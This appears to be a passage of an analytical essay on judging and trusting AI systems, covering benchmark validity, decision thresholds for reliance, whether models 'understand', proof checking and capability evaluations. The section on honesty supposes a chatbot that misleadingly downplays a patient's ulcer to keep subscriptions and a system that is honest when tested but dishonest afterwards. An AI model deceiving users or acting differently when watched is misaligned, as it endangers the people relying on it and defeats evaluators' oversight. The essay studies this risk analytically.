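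No correction of this kind works when developers change the system to suit the test, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes. This can happen without anyone cheating, because, as Bean and colleagues point out, when a benchmark is popular, the methods that survive are those that happen to raise scores on it. A developer who wanted to do well on Humanity's First Exam could train a model on thousands of pictures of objects to count. The model's score would rise, but it might make other simple mistakes as often as before.

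Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that evaluators add new kinds of ridiculous answer as they find them, rather than specify every kind in advance. They admit that this makes developers answerable for tests nobody has written yet, but think this is fair to ask of anyone who claims that a product understands something. Kelly and colleagues are doing something similar with a public competition, open until December 15, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

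An evaluator who writes new questions to look for failures will find them at a higher rate than users would, so the failure rate on those questions doesn't give a reliable estimate of the true rate. She can use these failures to improve her description of the domain, then draw a new random sample from it for the next test.

### Benchmarks that do not measure what they name

A test can meet every statistical requirement and still measure the wrong thing. **Construct validity** is the extent to which a test's scores are evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. A test of "medical understanding" that asks only for definitions could establish with 95% confidence that a model's average score is above 0.9, but that score would measure only how well the model defines medical terms.

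This weakness is widespread. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only about 53% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most omitted even the kind of calculation described above. The review covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024, and newer benchmarks may be better.

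GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, is one of the more carefully made benchmarks. Its creators described it as useful for studying informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of grade-school math, although models did much worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests contamination. They are less sure that it measures reasoning in general, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three.

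*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks that psychologists have used since the 1950s. If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other (*convergent validity*). Scores on the two tests should also be more closely related to each other than to scores on tests of different abilities (*discriminant validity*). Suppose a new multiple-choice pharmacology test ranks models in almost the same order as a multiple-choice history test, but in a different order from a set of realistic prescription cases. The pharmacology test then probably measures general knowledge or skill at multiple-choice questions more than an understanding of drugs.

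Which of the four criteria a test measures depends largely on the scoring function. Scoring only correctness gives evidence of grasp and some evidence of fit with the facts, but very little evidence of justification. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's calculations work for any score between 0 and 1, so an evaluator could also score whether a system changes its answer when someone reverses the evidence, or whether it keeps a correct answer when a user merely objects. The evaluator could then set a separate passing grade for each criterion. Neither they nor Baumberger proposes this, but it needs no new mathematics. If a system has to pass on every criterion, each test can use the full 5%, because a system that falls short on one criterion can pass overall only if it passes that criterion's test by chance.

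## From a judgement of understanding to a decision to trust

A system can pass a well-designed test and still be unsuitable to rely on. How reliable it has to be depends on the consequences of a wrong answer.

Say that relying on a correct answer gains G, relying on a wrong one loses L, and ignoring the system gains and loses nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, relying on it gains pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than zero only when:

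p > L/(L + G)

| Cost of a wrong answer | Chance of being right must exceed | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| L = G | 50% | Which chapter to revise first |
| L = 9G | 90% | Which clause to put in a lease |
| L = 999G | 99.9% | How much of a dangerous drug to give |

Ignoring the system usually does some harm too. A patient who doesn't get her blood thinner may have a stroke. If the harm from ignoring it is A, the threshold for trusting the system falls to (L − A)/(L + G), so when L is 9G and A equals G, it falls from 90% to 80%. If a doctor is available, the system also has to be a better choice than the doctor.

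The p in the formula is the chance that the system is right in a particular case, which can be very different from its average. Suppose a system is right about 99.9% of routine patients and 60% of unusual ones, and one patient in a hundred is unusual. Its average is 99.5%, well above a bar of 90%, but a doctor with an unusual patient should ignore the system's answer because 60% is below the bar. To apply the formula, she needs a way to estimate p for a patient unlike those the system has already seen.

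### A shortcut to judging competence

People have always had this problem with one another. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, suggest that they developed the concept of understanding to deal with it. Their **Proxy Hypothesis** has five steps:

1. People depend on pilots, doctors and teachers, so they constantly have to decide whom to rely on and whom to learn from.
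2. They are looking for *robust competence*, the ability to keep succeeding when conditions change.
3. Robust competence is hard to observe. It takes work to put together a track record, which usually covers routine conditions and can make a fragile skill look robust.
4. One source of robust competence is easier to check. Someone may have a mental model of how the parts of a domain depend on one another, and a few questions can often reveal whether she does.
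5. "Understanding" is the word for having such a model, and people treat signs of it as evidence of competence they haven't seen.

For example, a new driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that a faulty thermostat can stop the coolant from circulating, so he can work out what to repair. You could check that he knows this by asking him to explain the problem, which is much quicker than watching him do a hundred repairs.

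Competence can come from sources other than understanding. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of Achilles, whose success in battle owed more to strength and reflexes than to any theory of combat. People look for the quality that suits the task, such as strength for moving furniture or understanding for making a diagnosis.

Some philosophers, including Robert Brandom and Philipp Koralus, think competence is all that matters in understanding. Brandom holds that a student of mathematics should practice the moves until she has mastered them, rather than wait for an inner light to go on. Queloz and Beckmann reply that two people can have the same record and still differ in ways that matter for the next case. A student who memorized last year's exam answers might match one who learned the subject on that exam, but not on one with different questions.

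Errors can also be informative, because someone who understands a subject tends to make mistakes that follow from the limits of her model, while someone who doesn't makes erratic ones. EQUATION, the program that computes falling distances without air resistance, always errs in the same direction, so a user can allow for the error. Mitchell and Krakauer rely on this connection when they treat AI systems' unpredictable errors as a sign that the systems lack understanding.

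Whether the concept really developed in this way is hard to establish, but the hypothesis can be useful even if the history is wrong. It also gives a reason to expect trouble with machines. Queloz and Beckmann describe learning as a search for a model that makes this sum as small as possible:

(length of the data's description, given the model) + λ × (length of the model's own description)

The first term is small when the model predicts the data well, because only the surprises need recording. λ sets how much simplicity matters. People have to remember, show and teach their models, so they prefer a few principles, such as Kepler's three laws, to a thick book of planetary positions. A system trained only to predict has much less reason to be simple. Queloz and Beckmann therefore expect many AI systems to have *opaque understanding*, meaning that they predict accurately using a model too complicated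 to explain.

If they are right, asking for an explanation is a worse test of a machine's understanding than of a mechanic's, because a machine could understand something it can't explain, or explain how to do something it can't do.

### Whom people defer to

*Depth and deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2015) tested part of this idea in four online experiments on the difference between "knows why" and "understands why". If people use "understands" to pick out experts, they should demand a deeper explanation for "understands why" than for "knows why".

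In the first experiment, some participants read about a man who had learned that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit, but who couldn't answer any follow-up questions. They were more willing to say he knew why the orbit was odd than that he understood why. In the second, 99 people followed a student through four stages of learning why the dinosaurs died out. Ratings of knowledge and understanding both rose as he learned more, but at every stage after the first, the ratings for understanding were lower than those for knowledge.

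The other two experiments were about deference. Participants read eight stories in which someone accidentally pressed some keys and made an X appear on a computer screen. The characters ranged from near-complete beginners to a man who had learned more than anyone else about the hardware and software. Participants rated how well each character knew or understood why the X had appeared, and how useful the character would be as an expert. The researchers correlated each participant's ratings across the eight stories, and the table shows the average correlations.

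| Experiment | What the character would be useful for | Correlation with "knows why" | Correlation with "understands why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (65 people) | Saying how to make an X appear | 0.865 | 0.864 |
| Third | Solving another computer problem | 0.678 | 0.735 |
| Fourth (47 people) | Making an X appear, or advising on it | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Fourth | Solving another computer problem, or advising on it | 0.62 | 0.72 |

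For the fact in the story, the two words predicted deference equally well. For a new problem in the same field, "understands" predicted it better, as one would expect from the Proxy Hypothesis. In the fourth experiment, people also expected someone who understood to be able to fix the problem herself, as well as give good advice about it.

The evidence is fairly modest. Wilkenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't show what a concept is *for*, and the difference between the two words is small. They also excluded about as many people as they kept (63 in the third experiment and 55 in the fourth), for reasons such as wrong answers to comprehension questions. The experiments were about understanding why one thing happened, so the results may not apply to understanding a whole subject.

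### How people judge machines

No comparable experiment seems to have tested when people say that an AI system understands a subject, but two studies come close. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, some related to intelligence, such as knowing and reasoning, and others to experience, such as fear and happiness. The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing an answer they believed was ChatGPT's.

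People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice much more often. Those who credited it with more capacity for experience took it slightly less often, so participants didn't simply trust whatever seemed most human. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time, no more often than the participants' own first answers. They switched in 58% of the cases where the advice disagreed with them, but their average accuracy barely changed, going from 62.7% to 63.1%.

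This shows that people's reliance on a system can depend on what they think of it in general, even when its answers on the current task are mediocre. The participants weren't necessarily foolish, since the real ChatGPT would probably have done better.

A short video can also change what people think of a system. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed 470 participants either no video or a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions and remembering things. A second study of 604 people, nine months later, found the same effect. In that study, people who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted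 themselves. The videos didn't alter the models, so these differences in judgement can't have reflected differences in competence.

Visible reasoning may have a similar effect. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a model's written chain of thought can look like evidence of a mind at work and lead people to defer to the model. It cites a finding that people may trust an output more because it comes with an explanation, even if the explanation is random and unrelated to the output. Customers would soon notice if a mechanic explained a broken thermostat with random words, but a patient may be unable to tell whether a fluent medical explanation makes sense.

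### What a licensing exam shows

Professional exams rely on the same kind of shortcut. A bar exam score is a reason to trust a law graduate because graduates with that score usually also have experience and skills that the exam doesn't test. Chen and colleagues warn that a language model with the same score may lack these, so trust in it may be misplaced.

Some invented figures show how large the difference could be. Suppose that 70 of every 100 law graduates who take the exam could advise a client competently, and that 95% of those pass, as do 20% of the others. Then 66.5 competent graduates and 6 incompetent ones pass for every 100 who take it, so a graduate who passes has about a 92% chance of being competent.

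Now suppose that 70 of every 100 AI models could advise a client competently, and that 95% of those pass the exam too. But the other 30 have learned from so many practice questions that 90% of them also pass. On average, 66.5 competent models and 27 incompetent ones pass, so a model that passes has a 71% chance of being competent, hardly more than before it took the exam. Suppose also that wrong advice does nine times as much harm as good advice does good. Leaving aside that competent lawyers also make mistakes, a client who knew only the exam result could reasonably rely on the graduate but not on the model.

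The model's score is as real as the graduate's, but it is weaker evidence of competence because an incompetent model is much more likely to get that score than an incompetent graduate. An evaluator can get stronger evidence from a test that incompetent models fail, though that test may look nothing like a bar exam.

### Trying to do without the concept

Judgements of understanding are easily misled, but Queloz and Beckmann argue that the concept of understanding is unavoidable once somebody has to decide whether to trust an answer. Their **reintroduction argument** responds to two groups who would give the concept up. *Deflationists* hold that language models never understand anything, and that mathematical or statistical terms are enough to describe them. *Indifferentists* think it doesn't matter whether a model understands as long as its outputs are good.

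They return to the doctor whose AI model has proposed an intriguing diagnosis. First, she describes the model mathematically. It turns text into numbers, transforms them and returns a probability for each possible next word. This is true whether the diagnosis is brilliant or ludicrous, so it can't help her decide.

Next, she says that the model is matching patterns. But only some patterns deserve trust, so she has to separate them from the rest. The trustworthy ones presumably reflect how the disease produces its symptoms, while the rest reflect which words tend to appear together. This is the distinction between understanding and parroting, though she uses neither word.

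She might turn to benchmark scores instead, but a model can get a high score by using shortcuts. The model's record on similar patients would be more useful, except that she doesn't know which patients are similar until she knows what is wrong with this one. That leaves the process that produced the answer. Queloz and Beckmann argue that whatever she asks about it, she will end up using some philosopher's account of understanding:

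| The doctor's question | The account of understanding it matches |
|---|---|
| Would the model's answer change if the facts that cause the disease were different? | Knowing what depends on what |
| Does the model still succeed when the case is new or the wording changes? | Having a set of abilities |
| Does the diagnosis fit with what the model says about the disease's course and treatment? | Seeing how things connect |
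| Has the model found a rule behind many separate cases? | Unifying facts under a few principles |

The argument works well against anyone who thinks all pattern-matching is alike, but it is less convincing as a defense of the word "understanding". A deflationist could ask all four questions and still avoid the word because of what people assume when they hear it, such as that a model that explains a disease well can also diagnose it. Queloz and Beckmann themselves reject that assumption, so they propose a revised concept for AI. A hospital might be better off with four separate answers than with a statement that the model understands medicine, particularly if its staff would take "understands" in the ordinary sense.

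The doctor also can't answer most of these questions during an appointment. She could change a detail of the case and see whether the diagnosis changes, but she would need others to examine the model's internals. So the argument mostly gives her a reason to want better information from whoever evaluates the model.

### The case for relying on track records

Indifferentists have a better case than this argument suggests. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* gives the example of an AI washing machine that always underestimates how long it will take. Its owner learns from experience how far to trust the estimate, without needing to ask whether the machine understands laundry.

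Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and they were right to do so because it reliably relieved pain. Knowing the mechanism didn't prevent every surprise. The evidence that aspirin could contribute to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children recovering from viral infections, came around 1980 from comparing children who had the syndrome with children who had had similar infections without developing it.

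An indifferentist can also answer the objection about similar patients. The doctor doesn't need to know the disease to look up how the model has done with patients who have the same age, symptoms and test results. That record is evidence that whatever produced the earlier successes is still there, even if nobody knows what it is.

For common cases, I see no good answer to this from the other side that would justify ignoring the record.

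If a model has handled thousands of similar patients and their outcomes are known, the doctor should use those outcomes to decide whether to trust it, regardless of any judgement about its understanding.

The record is much less helpful when a patient is unusual, because few or none of the earlier patients will match her. This is where a judgement of understanding adds something. Suppose the doctor thinks the model either reasons from the causes of the disease, in which case it would be right about 98% of patients like this one, or relies on a shortcut, in which case it would be right about half the time. If q is the probability that it reasons from causes, then:

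p = 0.98q + 0.5(1 − q)

For p to exceed 90%, q must exceed about 83%. Evidence about the model's internals, or about how it responds to changed details, could raise or lower q even if nobody has tested the model on such a patient. The model's confidence could also help if it is well calibrated on unusual cases.

But if a wrong answer does 999 times as much harm as a right one does good, no value of q is high enough to justify trust. Even if the doctor were certain that the model reasoned from causes, it would be right only 98% of the time, and trust would require 99.9%. Queloz and Beckmann accordingly treat understanding as a reason for trust that other considerations can outweigh. A model may also understand a disease in depth but not reliably apply that understanding when it matters.

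### Checking the answer instead of the system

Sometimes nobody has to trust the system, because there is a reliable way to check its answer. In mathematics, for example, a person or an AI model can write out every step of a proof in a proof language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. A proof that passes is valid even if it came from a program that tried steps at random.

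AI models produced some very large proofs of this kind in 2026. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to write a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, in the human proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the main result is proved in Lean. Mathematicians can accept that result without deciding whether the model understands topology.

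They still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what they think it means, since a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless. Checking this takes human understanding, but a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

Few other fields have anything as good. Programmers can test software, and can sometimes prove that it meets a specification, but the specification may leave out something users need. In law, a program can confirm that a cited case exists, but not that a judge will find the argument persuasive. In medicine, the result of a treatment may come too late to help the patient, and nobody sees what would have happened with a different treatment. History and public policy have no checker of this kind, and nobody can check a forecast for 2050 until then.

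An imperfect check can still be valuable. If a system is right with probability p, and a check passes every correct answer and a share m of the wrong ones, then an answer that passes is right with probability:

p/(p + (1 − p)m)

If a system is right 90% of the time, and a check catches nine in ten of its wrong answers without rejecting any right ones, 98.9% of the answers that pass are right. To reach 99.9%, the check would have to catch about 99.1% of the wrong answers. If the system were right 99% of the time, catching about 90% of them would be enough. The system's own accuracy therefore matters more where checks are weak, as they are in medicine. The figures also assume that the check works equally well on unusual cases. If the check is a second AI model that learned from the same textbooks, it might miss exactly the errors that the first one makes.

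### Competence without honesty

A system can understand a subject very well and still give misleading answers. A chatbot that learned in training to maximize subscription renewals might understand that blood thinners are dangerous for a patient with an ulcer and still play down the ulcer. Its understanding would even help it mislead, because it could identify which facts to leave out.

The doctor's estimate of p therefore has to cover both whether the system works out the right answer and whether it then reports that answer. If the system has a 98% chance of working out the right answer and, having done so, a 95% chance of reporting it, the doctor has about a 93% chance of getting the right answer. Ordinary tests may not reveal a failure to report the answer, since a system that recognizes a test could be honest during the test and dishonest afterwards.

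Licensing bodies treat competence and honesty separately. American states investigate the character of people who apply to become lawyers, because an exam on contract law can't show who would steal from a client. AI systems have no established equivalent. Proof checking avoids the problem because a sound checker rejects invalid proofs even from a dishonest system, though the system could still offer a valid proof of a subtly different statement.

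Some decisions depend on whether a model is competent enough to be dangerous. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher risk threshold for biology, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) records that Anthropic had already treated that earlier model as reaching a lower threshold, for weapons that aren't novel. In a decision like this, the most serious mistake is to conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. A low score is weak evidence that the ability is missing, because the test may have failed to activate it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.
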